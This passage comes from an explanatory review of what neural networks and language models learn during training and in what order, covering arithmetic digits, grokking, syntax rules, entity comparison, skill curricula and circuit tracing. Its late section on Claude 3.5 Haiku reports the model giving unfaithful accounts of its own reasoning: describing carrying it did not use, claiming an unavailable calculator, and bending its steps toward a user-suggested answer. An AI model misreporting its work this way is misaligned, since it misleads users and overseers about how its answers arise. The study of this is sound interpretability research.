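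The mixing errors also depended on the two middle numbers in these lists having the same third digit, an 8. When the researchers changed one of the 8s to a 7, the errors disappeared, even though the second and last digits still conflicted. This suggests that the model copies a number one digit at a time and can switch from one number to the other when both have the same digit in the same place. If so, conflicting digits make these errors more likely but are not enough to cause them.

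### Larger models and worked steps

These models are very small, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the addition task with models of 20 million and 100 million parameters. The larger models took more steps to learn it, but still learned the digits from the highest down. Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model pretrained on general text, learned them in the same order when the researchers fine-tuned it on plain sums. It got none of the sums right before fine-tuning and had not reached 100% accuracy after 200,000 steps. Pretraining therefore did not give this model the school procedure, but a model that starts out unable to add is a weak test of what pretraining can provide.

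The researchers also trained the standard model to write out intermediate steps, known as a scratchpad, before giving the answer. In one version, it grouped the digits by column. For the sum 349 + 102 + 382 + 907, it would write 100(3+1+3+9) + 10(4+0+8+0) + 1(9+2+2+7). In a second version, it also wrote the total of each column. The first scratchpad reduced training from about 60,000 training steps to 10,000, and the second to 1,000. With the first, the model still learned the answer's digits from the highest place down, but with the second it learned the thousands digit first and the other three almost together.

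This supports the paper's conclusion that scratchpads do not restore the human order. They did reduce the training needed 60-fold, a large effect, and writing out the column totals nearly removed the hundreds-to-units sequence. When the text contains the intermediate results, the model no longer has to learn them from the digits of the answer.

### When reversing the digits helps

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) had already found, in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, that reversed answers were much easier to learn. They trained a model of the same 10.6-million-parameter design to add two numbers of up to three digits. With plain answers, accuracy levelled off at just over 85%, even with 10,000 training examples. With reversed answers, it jumped to nearly 100% somewhere between 1,000 and 4,000 examples.

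They attribute the difference to how much of the question the model needs for each digit. An algorithm that writes the highest digit first needs all the digits of both numbers from the start, while one that writes the units first needs only the two digits in the current column and the carry at each step. The second algorithm is simpler, so it should take fewer examples to learn.

Lee and colleagues put a marker at both ends of each reversed example but not of the plain ones. Such formatting can itself improve accuracy, so their comparison did not fully isolate the effect of reversal. Two later experiments found the same advantage. Bachmann and Nagarajan padded all numbers to a fixed length, and their models also learned reversed three-digit sums from fewer examples. When they hid the earlier digits of the answer during training, plain addition improved, but not as much as it did with reversal.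 Some of the difficulty of the plain format may therefore come from teacher forcing, since the leading digits of a sum can reveal information about later ones.

In *Training LLMs Beyond Next Token Prediction*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tried every possible order of the answer's digits on several tasks.

| Task | Plain | Reversed | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two 3-digit numbers | 85.09% | 99.99% | 99.99% (reversed) |
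| Multiplying two 2-digit numbers | 70.15% | 95.35% | 98.22% |
| Multiplying two 3-digit numbers | 71.43% | 88.15% | 99.66% |

Reversal is therefore the best order for adding two numbers but not for multiplication, where the best orders begin with the tens digit. These figures measure how quickly the models learn more than their final ability, because the researchers compared all the orders at the point where the best one had levelled off. For a pretrained Qwen model fine-tuned on a mixture of tasks, the addition scores differed by only 0.5 percentage points (99.3% against 99.8%).

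Yang and colleagues also use mutual information to choose an order, but their ranking is nearly the opposite. They measure how much information the whole question provides about each digit of the answer and write the digit with the most information first. Since the question determines every digit, this is the digit's entropy. The units digit of a sum has 3.32 bits, while the leading digit of a two-number sum, which is 0 or 1, has at most 1 bit. Zhao and colleagues measure the information from one input digit at a time, which puts the leading digit first. The whole-question measure describes how much a correct digit narrows down the answer, while the single-digit measure describes how easily a network can begin to learn that digit, so the best digit to write first may also be the hardest to learn first.

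The findings on learning order agree better than those on speed. Zhao's group also trained models on sums of two numbers, and these too learned the highest digit first in both formats. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, independently found that small transformers learning multi-digit addition could already predict the final carry while the overall loss was still on its first plateau. In a simpler task, they traced the plateau to the model slowly learning which inputs to attend to for each output. When they gave a new model the trained attention weights, it learned the rest quickly, without a significant plateau.

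It is unclear why reversal speeds up learning when adding two numbers and slows it down when adding four. The experiments differ in more than how many numbers are added. Lee and colleagues measured how many examples a model needed, up to 10,000, with a deliberately balanced mix of carries. Zhao and colleagues used a million uniformly random examples and measured training steps. A format could easily need fewer examples but more steps.

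### Exact rules that arrive late

A network can also follow a poor rule for a long time before it learns an exact one. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of a table, such as the table for division modulo 97, in which only remainders after dividing by 97 count. Each number was an arbitrary symbol to the network. With half of the table as training data, the network got nearly all the training entries right within 1,000 steps, but it got hardly any of the missing entries right until about 100,000 steps. By about a million steps, it got nearly all of those right too. The researchers named this delayed generalization grokking.

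Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what rule such a network had learned. Their one-layer transformer added numbers modulo 113 after training on 30% of the possible pairs. It turned each number into an angle, much as a clock face does with hours, and added numbers by combining rotations. For each candidate answer $c$, the score was close to a weighted sum of terms

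$$\cos\!\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),\qquad w_k=\frac{2\pi k}{113},$$

over five values of $k$. Each cosine is at its highest when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo 113. For other values of $c$ the five waves mostly cancel out. Removing these five frequencies from the network reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

Nobody teaches addition this way, but the rule gives the right answer for every pair. A rule can therefore be very different from the expected one without being a shortcut.

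The network also learned the rotation rule more gradually than its accuracy suggested. For about the first 1,400 passes through the data, it memorised the training pairs. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it developed the rule, although its loss on new pairs hardly changed. Accuracy on new pairs rose only afterwards, when weight decay, a part of training that steadily shrinks the parameters, removed the memorised answers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes much the same sequence, in which memorisation is followed by two stages of generalisation.

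Grokking depends on training conditions, including the amount of data. Nanda and colleagues did not see it without weight decay or some other regularization, although the most dramatic run by Power and colleagues had no weight decay. In one of Power and colleagues' tasks, when the training set covered 25% to 30% of the table, removing 1% of the data increased the median time to generalize by 40% to 50%. With much larger training sets, accuracy on training and new entries rises at about the same time. The networks only memorized some tables, such as the one for $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97, within the available training time, even when trained on 95% of the entries.

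These results also limit the mutual-information account. In modular addition, one number alone provides no information about the answer, and there is no carry to learn first, yet the networks still learn an exact rule. A lack of simple correlations can therefore slow learning without preventing it. The modular networks had an easier problem in other ways, though. Each number was a single token, and the network that Nanda's group studied saw the same 3,800 or so pairs thousands of times. The four-number addition model saw each of its million examples only about 30 times in 60,000 steps.

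*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that whether the rotation rule works is a separate question from why gradient descent finds it. The paper looks for the answer to the second question in the statistics of the training data, as Zhao's group did for ordinary addition.

### Whether the order matters if the error ends near zero

One could argue that the order of learning is unimportant, because the finished model may follow a perfectly good rule that it happened to learn from the top down. The addition models end with an error near zero, and they didn't achieve this by memorising, since a million examples are only a millionth of the $10^{12}$ possible questions.

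The addition results give this reply a good deal of support. Zhao and colleagues gave unusual sums to models that were more than 97% accurate on ordinary sums with reversed answers.

| Unusual sums | Two numbers | Three numbers | Four numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest possible carry in every column | 99.99% | 99.48% | 95.17% |
| All numbers share their first two digits | 99.98% | 99.15% | 97.07% |
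| The answer is within 2 of a multiple of 1,000 | 98.03% | 97.22% | 95.25% |

Accuracy falls as the number of addends increases, but a model following a seriously wrong rule would score far below 95% on sums chosen for their difficult carries.

Sorting is a more worrying case. A model trained on uniformly random numbers from 0 to 9999 sorted lists of the same kind with perfect accuracy, but it often failed on rarer kinds of list. Nine in ten of the training numbers have four digits, and they seldom share their first three. Only about two in 100,000 random lists contain one number of each length from one to four digits. On such lists, for example 15, 4, 5303 and 920, the model was right less than 10% of the time. On numbers that differed only in the last digit, its accuracy on that digit stayed at around 70%.

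The order of learning also matters when training stops early. A model halfway through learning addition gets the leading digits right and the final ones wrong, so its mistakes look more plausible than random ones. A language model's pretraining text contains arithmetic among many other things, and developers don't keep training until the last digit of every sum is right.

These results don't prove that learning the subskills in an unusual order causes the brittleness. A simpler explanation for the sorting model's failure on mixed lengths is that its training data hardly ever included a list with all four lengths. A model that had learned the subskills in the textbook order might have failed in the same way. To test whether the order matters, researchers would need to train two models to the same accuracy on the same examples, one learning in the textbook order and the other in the order models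 usually follow, and then compare them on unusual questions. Zhao and colleagues did not do this. Their test of ten existing language models on lengthened word problems can't show whether the order matters either, because nobody tracked the order in which those models learned to add.

Teaching a model in the textbook order may not be enough for it to learn column addition. The models that Lee and colleagues trained on reversed sums could add numbers they had never seen, even when the training data left out half of all three-digit numbers. But when no training number had a 5 in the units place, accuracy on sums with a 5 there was only 66%, although the models had seen many 5s in the other columns. The models also struggled to add numbers of a length that was missing from the training data. A person who knows column addition can apply it to any digit in any column and to numbers of any length.

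## Controlled and public training runs on text

Researchers can't calculate the correlations in ordinary text as exactly as those in random sums, but they can still study how a model learns its rules from text. They can follow one training run through its checkpoints, or train several models on data that differ in one respect and compare what the models learn. Biderman and colleagues call these approaches complementary. Some recent studies use both, altering the training data of small models and then looking for the same behaviour in the public checkpoints of larger ones.

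### Two rules for forming a question

English speakers turn a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb such as "does" to the front. Two rules give the right question for "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait". The linear rule moves the first auxiliary, and the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The sentence "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" is a conflict test. The hierarchical rule, which is correct in English, gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

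Earlier researchers had mostly credited the architecture or the training objective when a network learned the hierarchical rule. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, studied the training data instead. They trained six-layer transformers by next-token prediction on an artificial English with a 72-word vocabulary. Every question in the training data fitted both rules. The models also had to copy statements, and the researchers varied the grammar of those statements while keeping the questions ambiguous.

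The position of the relative clauses affected which rule the models learned. In a centre-embedded statement, a relative clause separates the subject from its verb, as when "who doesn't sing" follows the subject "the unicorn", while in a right-branching statement the clause comes at the end. Without centre-embedded statements, none of the models learned the hierarchical rule with any of 50 random seeds. When the only statements they had to copy were centre-embedded, they strongly favoured it. All the models answered the ordinary test questions perfectly.

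Qin and colleagues explain this by what helps a model predict the next word. In a right-branching sentence the verb follows its subject closely, so a bigram rule can predict it. When a clause of varying length separates the two, a bigram rule fails, and the model has to track which verb belongs to which subject. The copying task never required the models to form a question, so they must have carried this way of handling sentences over to question formation. A second task, in which models put verbs into the present tense, gave a similar result. As the share of centre-embedded sentences rose from 5% to 50%, most models stopped matching the verb to the nearest noun and matched it to the subject instead.

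The variety of sentence structures also affected what the models learned. With fewer than five different structures among the copied statements, the models applied the hierarchical rule to structures they had seen but not to new ones. With 50 or more, they reliably learned the general rule. With numbers in between, their accuracy on conflict tests rose and fell during training. When the researchers made 99% of the copied statements right-branching and varied only the structures in the remaining 1%, more variety made the models settle on the linear rule instead. Variety therefore helped the models settle on a general rule, and the mix of sentences determined which one.

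### What the random seed decides

With mixed data, models trained on the same sentences could learn opposite rules. Qin and colleagues trained 50 models on each of five mixtures. Every model whose behaviour had stabilised got either all or none of the conflict tests right. The others kept switching between the rules, although their accuracy on ordinary questions stayed steady.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 80 seeds per mixture and twice as many training steps. When 10% of the copied statements were centre-embedded, some models scored 0% on the conflict tests and others scored between 80% and 100%. Some models still learned the linear rule even when all the copied statements were centre-embedded. An average hides this kind of split. For example, if eight models out of ten are always right and two are always wrong, the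 average score is 80%, although no model scores 80%.

Larger models followed a single rule more consistently, but it was not always the correct one. With 90% centre-embedded statements, the three-layer models' scores on the conflict tests clustered around 70%, and few of these models followed either rule throughout. Most six-layer models scored 100%, while a few scored 0%.

To test whether random seeds matter in a real language model, the researchers reset the final attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 with 80 different seeds, then trained each copy on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mix, most copies of the half-billion-parameter model failed to answer in the required format. At 10%, some copies still failed, while the rest scored at chance or better. Above 20%, all of them scored at about chance or better. Every copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter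 model reached that level at 10%. The training loss showed no such split, so it could not be used to tell which copies had learned the format.

Resetting two parts of a finished model is a much smaller change than retraining it from scratch, so we can't infer from this experiment how much complete pretraining runs would differ. Van der Wal and co-authors trained 50 further Pythia models and found consistent learning phases across seeds and sizes, which is some evidence that the broad course of pretraining is stable. Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers who average over seeds have already decided to treat the differences as noise. That would be a mistake for question formation, because the seed can determine which rule the model learns.

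### Which of two countries is larger?

A model trained on ordinary text may have more than two rules available. Asked whether France or Brazil is larger, it could compare their areas, choose the country that its training text mentions more often, or always choose the country named first. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* traces all three rules through training, using the data and checkpoints of OLMo-2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The OLMo-2 training text mentions France about 211 million times and Brazil about 67 million times, so a model that goes by frequency will choose France.

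To find out which strategy a model is using at a checkpoint, the researchers fit a logistic regression to its choices. For a question that names country 1 and then country 2, the regression predicts

$$\Pr(\text{model chooses country 1})=\sigma\!\left(b+w_f\log\frac{n_1}{n_2}+w_v\log\frac{v_1}{v_2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, $n$ is how often the model has seen a country mentioned so far, and $v$ is its area. The weights $w_f$ and $w_v$ measure how far the choices follow frequency and area, and $b$ measures a preference for the country named first. The test includes every pair in both orders. For France and then Brazil, the frequency term is 0.50 and the area term −1.19, using logarithms to base 10. When Brazil comes first, both change sign. A model that chooses the first country both times can therefore be explained only by $b$.

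Frequency and area are hard to separate because larger countries tend to get more mentions (the correlation is 0.62 on a logarithmic scale). The researchers therefore remove one feature at a time and measure how much worse the regression predicts the model's choices. A feature then gets credit only for choices that the other two can't explain.

The researchers first trained models with 163 million parameters on two passes through about a billion tokens. Models of this size don't learn the comparison from natural text alone, so the researchers replaced a small part of the text with artificial sentences that name the larger of two countries. In every condition, the models relied on frequency at first. This phase peaked at step 200 and was over by about step 1,000. The models' later behavior depended on the number of artificial sentences.

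| Share of artificial sentences | Strategy after the frequency phase |
|---|---|
| 0% | Position, until the end of training |
| 0.01% | Position, until the end of training |
| 0.1% | Position, then the correct comparison from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | The correct comparison within the first 1,000 steps, with no position phase |

The test used the same wording as the artificial sentences, so the models could have memorised the answers. To check this, the researchers trained another model with 1% artificial sentences but left a fifth of the 23,220 country pairs out of those sentences. Late in training, area explained the model's choices on the withheld pairs about as well as on the others, so the model had learned more than a list of pairs.

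They also tested whether uneven frequencies cause the frequency phase. In ordinary text a few names are very common and most are rare, which is called a Zipfian distribution. The natural text in these runs mentioned the most common country 165,998 times and the least common 26 times. When the researchers selected different passages so that nearly every country appeared about 10,000 times, the frequency phase became much weaker. It almost disappeared when the artificial sentences also mentioned all countries equally often, and the models learned the correct comparison earliest in that condition. When the task was to compare people's birth years, the frequencies in the artificial sentences had a greater effect, perhaps because natural text mentions most of those people so rarely.

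The OLMo-2 models were trained only on natural text. All four sizes relied on frequency at their earliest checkpoints and then on position. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters still relied on position after about 4 trillion tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model began comparing areas correctly after about 1 trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion.

Accuracy is a misleading measure of this development. The 1-billion model was right 67% of the time after 5 billion tokens but 44% after 693 billion. It could have got worse without forgetting any geography, by switching from a shortcut that correlates with area to one that is right exactly half the time.

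The researchers also tested whether the early frequency phase could instead reflect partial knowledge of which countries are large. They ran nine kinds of comparison, including film revenues and university founding dates, and asked each in both directions. A model with partial knowledge should tend to avoid the more frequent name when asked for the smaller country. At the first checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model, frequency best explained the model's choices in 15 of the 18 versions, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller value, where the more frequent name is usually wrong.

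The researchers suggest that the two smaller OLMo-2 models lacked the capacity to learn the comparison. Size can't be the whole explanation, because a model with 163 million parameters learned it when 0.1% of its data was about the task. Larger models may instead be able to learn it when a smaller share of their data is about the task, though the 163-million-parameter model also had the advantage of training on the exact wording of the test.

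### A rule that a model learns and then loses

In entity comparison, models start with shortcuts and some end with the correct rule. Models can also go from the correct rule to a shortcut. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained transformers with 11.5 million parameters on filtered web text and tested whether they chose the right pronoun for a name. Given "Sue cried because", a model should find "she" more probable than "he". Since "he" is more common overall, girls' names serve as conflict tests and boys' names as a control. In one run, accuracy on new items with girls' names reached 94% by step 925 but was near zero by step 3,500. The model still chose the right pronoun for boys' names. The researchers had not changed the data, which still contained evidence for the rule. The term "ungrokking" comes from grokking, the delayed learning of an exact rule.

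Models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, kept the rule in all nine runs. None of the nine web runs ended with accuracy above 80%, the threshold for keeping the rule. It is less certain how cleanly the web models lost the rule, because the paper's table of outcomes labels most of these runs unstable, meaning that accuracy was still changing when training stopped.

Li and Sreedhar attribute the difference to support frequency, the number of cases per token of training text that support the rule. For the pronoun rule, they count each "she" that follows a girl's name or another female cue within 16 tokens. TinyStories has one such case per 600 tokens. In the web runs, the amount of distinct text affected how far accuracy fell, but no amount preserved the rule. The web measurements are poor because the tokenizer splits girls' names into several tokens, so the counter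 found none of them. A simpler count gave about 0.46 supporting cases for every competing one. Li and Sreedhar also made two predictions about how the outcomes of different grammatical rules would rank by their relative support, and both failed.

They track the competition between the two pronouns with a log-probability margin, averaged over a set $\mathcal{P}$ of prompts with female cues:

$$\text{CM}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{P}}\big[\ln p(\text{she}\mid x)-\ln p(\text{he}\mid x)\big]$$

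A positive margin favours "she". In the TinyStories runs that drew on the full collection, the margin ended at +3.68 nats, which makes "she" about 40 times as probable as "he" on a typical prompt. In the web runs that drew on the full set of web text, it ended at −0.52 nats. In both web runs where the measure passed its checks, the margin crossed zero within 100 steps of the start of the collapse. This close timing was nearly inevitable, because the accuracy test counts an item as right when "she" is more probable than "he", which means that the item's margin is positive.

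In the TinyStories models, a simple classifier could identify the gender of the name 96% of the time from the last layer's internal activity at the point where the model predicts the pronoun. In the web models, its accuracy ended at 56%, where guessing would give 50%. The web models had therefore largely stopped carrying the name's gender forward to the pronoun. If the rule had still been intact but outweighed by a stronger preference for "he", the gender would have remained easy to detect.

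### Removing and adding evidence

TinyStories and web text differ in many ways besides support frequency, so Li and Sreedhar also edited TinyStories directly. They changed "she" to "he" after girls' names in a chosen share of cases and trained new models on the result. When the two pronouns became about equally common after girls' names, the margin fell from +3.68 to +0.27, but no model clearly lost the rule. When they changed every case, all three models lost the rule and the margin fell to −2.99. An intermediate edit damaged unrelated abilities, so they discarded its accuracy results.

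They repeated the test with the rule that "an" comes before a vowel. The original stories contain 485,862 cases of correct "an" and 20,731 of "a" before a vowel. If the researchers change a share $p$ of the correct cases, the new ratio of supporting to opposing cases is

$$r=\frac{(1-p)\times 485{,}862}{20{,}731+p\times 485{,}862}.$$

| Share of "an" changed to "a" | Supporting cases per opposing case | Mean accuracy on the rule |
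|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.4 | 96% |
| 50% | 0.92 | 67% |
| 66.7% | 0.47 | 49% |
| 75% | 0.32 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 13% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

Accuracy on pronouns, negation and irregular past tenses stayed within five percentage points of its original level, so the edit affected this rule in particular. This is good evidence that the balance of examples in the training text controls which form the model prefers. But each edit turns a supporting example into an opposing one, so after the larger edits "a apple" is the better prediction, and a model that prefers it has learned its training text correctly. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a rule disappears when examples of it merely become rare. Li and Sreedhar note that other researchers removed the direct evidence for a construction and found that models still learned it from related ones.

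Adding evidence had much less effect. Li and Sreedhar inserted documents that pair girls' names with "she" and boys' names with "he" into the web text, at up to three times the rate at which such evidence appears in TinyStories. No model recovered the rule while also passing the control test. Li and Sreedhar then put all the extra documents before the point where the rule usually collapses. One of the three models scored 100% while the documents lasted but lost the rule after they ended.

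They conclude that a rule is easier to destroy than to restore, but the two experiments are not exact opposites. The removal experiment changed the pronouns that follow the kind of names used in the test, while the added documents used other names to avoid teaching the answers directly. To succeed, the model therefore had to generalise from one set of names to another, and the evidence about Sue stayed the same. A closer comparison would add evidence about the tested names and check for generalisation separately.

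Model size also affects whether a model keeps a rule it has learned. In the public Pythia checkpoints, models of every size from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters learned the pronoun rule early. The smallest model later lost it most completely, and the collapse no longer occurred by 410 million parameters. Small models may be unable to keep every useful distinction, and so lose the ones that seldom reduce their prediction error. If so, larger models might lose rarer rules in the same way, but nobody has tested this.

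Models can also lose a rule by memorising their training data, and larger models are more prone to this. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, trained small transformers on artificial languages in which a word from one category always precedes a word from another. The models soon applied the pattern to new pairs of words. During very long training on the same sentences, the larger models gave more and more probability to the exact combinations they had seen and became worse at predicting valid new ones. The smallest model kept the pattern. These models saw a small dataset many times, whereas the web models in Li and Sreedhar's study lost their rule without memorising their test sentences.

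### The order of whole skills

The studies so far each follow one rule closely. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) follows 91 short tasks through the checkpoints of ten public models with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. Of these tasks, 53 are simple, such as copying a string, forming a plural or naming a capital city. The other 38 combine simpler steps. In one, the model must turn "run" into "RUNNING", which requires both the "-ing" form and capital letters.

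Liu and colleagues propose that models acquire skills in a stable order during pretraining, and that they learn the parts of a composite skill before the whole. They call this the implicit curriculum hypothesis. They dated each skill to the first checkpoint where accuracy exceeded 80%, and compared the order in two models by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Across the 45 pairs of models, the correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. The models learned copying first, followed by simple changes to words, then translation and knowledge of the world, and later multi-step arithmetic.

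The agreement depends on how the researchers define learning. When Liu and colleagues counted a skill as learned once a model reached 80% of its own best score, the average correlation fell to 0.50. They argue that this definition is misleading because a weak model can reach 80% of a very low score early. That objection is fair, but the fixed threshold puts all the tasks that a model never learned in a tie for last place, and these include many that require reversing a word. Part of the agreement therefore comes from tasks that were too hard for most of the models.

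In 54 of 76 cases, a composite task appeared no earlier than its parts. In another 19 it appeared before one of them, and in 3 before both. This count overstates the evidence for a strict order, because ties count as agreement and the checkpoints are about 20 billion tokens apart. The 3 cases where the composite task appeared before both parts all involve naming a first letter. The simple version of that task gives the model a whole sentence, while the composite versions give it a single word, so the simple version may have been harder.

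Liu and colleagues could also predict the learning curve of a composite task from the curves of other tasks with similar internal representations. The predictions were much less accurate when they used only the curves of the simple tasks, so how a model learns a combination doesn't follow directly from how it learns the parts.

### A human-like order and a strange one

This order looks much more like a school curriculum than the one Zhao and colleagues found when models learned to add, which started with the highest digit. The results are compatible because Liu and colleagues measure whole tasks and count an answer as right only if every character is correct. A model that gets the first three digits of a sum right and the last one wrong scores zero. They would also miss the model's progress from the first digit to the last if it happened between two checkpoints.

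Tasks also differ in whether learning the whole requires learning the parts first. A model can hardly turn "run" into "RUNNING" unless it can form "running", so it naturally learns to form "running" first. But it can estimate the leading digit of a sum without adding the units exactly. We can therefore expect models to learn in a human-like order when a skill requires its parts, and perhaps in a different order when people just happen to learn the parts first.

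Knowing when a model learned a skill also doesn't show which rule it used. A model can score above 80% by using a shortcut if the test contains few conflict cases. And since Liu and colleagues record the first checkpoint above the threshold, a skill that a model later loses still counts as learned. When they required accuracy to stay above the threshold for three consecutive checkpoints, the average correlation was 0.79, so brief jumps in accuracy don't explain much of the agreement. This stricter requirement would still count a skill that the model lost much later.

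### What changing the data can establish

Checkpoints show when a behaviour appears, but a model learns thousands of things at once, and many of them could be responsible. In the OLMo-2 checkpoints, early choices follow how often each country is mentioned, which also correlates with its area and probably with other facts about it. The small-model experiment supports a causal claim because the researchers changed the number of mentions and the frequency phase weakened. The edits to "a" and "an" support a similar claim about the balance of evidence, because they change that balance without the many other differences between TinyStories and web text.

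Nobody has yet run such an experiment on the implicit curriculum. Liu and colleagues compared models from different developers, including one whose data contained a large share of code, but all the models learned from broadly similar text. They could have learned skills in the same order because of that text, the difficulty of the tasks or gradient descent. To test whether composite skills depend on their parts, researchers could remove most of the evidence for one simple skill from the training data and see whether the skills built on it appear later. Zhao and colleagues did something similar in arithmetic. They stopped training a model on the thousands digit, and it failed to learn the lower digits.

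But altering the data can introduce new differences. To make all countries equally frequent, the researchers in the entity study had to drop many passages about American politics and include more about rarely mentioned places. This also changed the mix of topics, which the researchers acknowledge may have affected the results.

Experiments that alter the training data also need several seeds, because models trained on the same data can learn different rules. Zhao, Qin and colleagues used 80 seeds per mixture, so they could see that changing the data shifted the share of models that followed each rule. The experiments on countries and pronouns used three seeds per condition. If one run in ten ended with a different rule, there would be a 73% chance that none of the three runs would show it.

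Finally, the researchers who studied countries and pronouns changed the data only for models with at most 163 million parameters. The larger models show the same phases in the same order, which makes a common cause plausible, but the entity researchers say they have no causal evidence at that scale. The Pythia results are a reason for caution, since the pronoun rule collapsed most deeply at 70 million parameters and did not collapse at 410 million.

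## Examining the rules inside trained models

Researchers can rarely afford to retrain a large language model to find out what caused a behaviour, but they can examine the finished model. They can trace the computation that leads to an answer, or they can fine-tune the model on a little new data and see how it extrapolates, which gives some idea of the rules it tends to learn. The best-known tracing studies are about arithmetic, and the fine-tuning studies use small artificial worlds such as board games and planetary orbits.

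### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) traced how four pretrained language models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The main example was Llama3-8B, which represents every number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it produces the answer, 158, in one step.

The researchers used activation patching to find which components matter. They ran the model on one prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and saved its internal activity. Then they ran it on "226 − 68 =" but replaced one component's output with the saved output from the first run. If the correct answer, 158, became much less probable, that component was important. They found that a few attention heads copy information about the numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt, where the feedforward layers in the second half of the network produce the answer. Such a set of components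 is called a circuit.

They then checked how much of the model's behaviour the circuit explains, by replacing the activity of everything outside it with average values. The measure, called faithfulness, is

$$F=\frac{N(\text{circuit})-N(\text{nothing})}{N(\text{whole model})-N(\text{nothing})}$$

where $N$ is the score of the correct answer divided by the highest score of any token. The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 over the four basic operations. This isn't an accuracy, and it covers only problems that the model already got right.

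About 200 neurons in each of the later feedforward layers (1.5% of the layer's neurons) were enough for the arithmetic. Most of them responded to a simple pattern. One was active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to even numbers, particular digits, or two equal numbers. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics" because the answer comes from adding up many small contributions in no particular order.

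A simplified example shows how this can give an exact answer without any neuron borrowing a ten or subtracting one digit from another. Suppose one group of neurons adds 2 to the score of every number from 150 to 180, another adds 2 to every number from 140 to 165, and a third adds 2 to every number ending in 8. The correct answer, 158, is the only number that gets all three, for a total of 6. Numbers that get only two, such as 155 and 168, total 4, which makes each of them about one-seventh as probable as 158.

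The effects of switching off neurons support this account. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems to which that heuristic applies, and by less on other problems. Accuracy didn't fall to zero because the model also uses other heuristics on each problem.

The difference between a heuristic and an algorithm depends partly on how the network is described. The small network that Nanda's group analyzed adds numbers modulo 113 by an exact rule based on rotations. Its individual neurons respond to regular patterns in the inputs, and someone who looked at them one at a time might call those heuristics too. Nikankin and colleagues know of evidence that language models use similar wave-like features for addition, but consider them only one part of the mixture. They classified 91% of the important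 neurons, but they drew up the categories after looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that such categories reflect human ideas.

They also point out that the textbook method needs separate digits. A model that receives 226 as one token has no separate digits to subtract, so it would first have to learn which digits each number contains. A model that receives one digit at a time might learn a different rule.

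### One sum, two paths

Researchers at Anthropic traced a single sum in more detail in a 2025 study on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. They examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model that is now several generations old. They looked at features rather than single neurons. Features are patterns of internal activity that a second network learns to pick out. The researchers then graphed how the features influence one another and the answer.

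For 36 + 59, the graph has two parallel paths. On the rough path, features for "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" activate a feature for "the sum is near 92". On the precise path, a feature for numbers ending in 9 feeds into one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. This second feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and it activates "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

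Neither path carries a 1. The rough estimate replaces the carry, and the answer is right as long as the estimate falls between 90 and 100. If the estimate were 88, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85, which is also what a child gets by forgetting to carry. So we couldn't tell from that mistake alone which method had gone wrong.

The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It answered that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the answer in this longer conversation too, and found the same features. They think the model learned to add and learned to explain addition through different processes. The explanations in its training text describe carrying, so it describes carrying when someone asks for an explanation.

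So if someone expected the model to use the schoolbook method, asking it would confirm their mistake. But this was a single exchange, and the model had been told to answer in one word, so it had no chance to write out any steps. Anthropic notes in its summary of the research that people can't fully describe how their own brains work either.

Written reasoning is only sometimes accurate. When Claude 3.5 Haiku needed the square root of 0.64 for one step of a problem, the graph showed that it did use the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of 23423, which it can't compute directly, it claimed to have used a calculator it didn't have. The graph suggests that it guessed. In another case, the user had suggested an answer, and the model adjusted its steps to reach it.

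These graphs are incomplete. In other parts of the study, the researchers often had to push features far beyond their normal activity to change the model's behaviour, which they took as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. The graphs also leave out what determines where the model directs its attention.

### The same neurons in different formats

People would also expect a model to use one method of adding wherever a sum comes up, and here the evidence is closer to the expectation. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in citations of the journal *Polymer* and in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict when an observation would end. Volume 36 of *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and the model can predict the year by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two 9s, the predicted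 year changed from 1995 to 1998.

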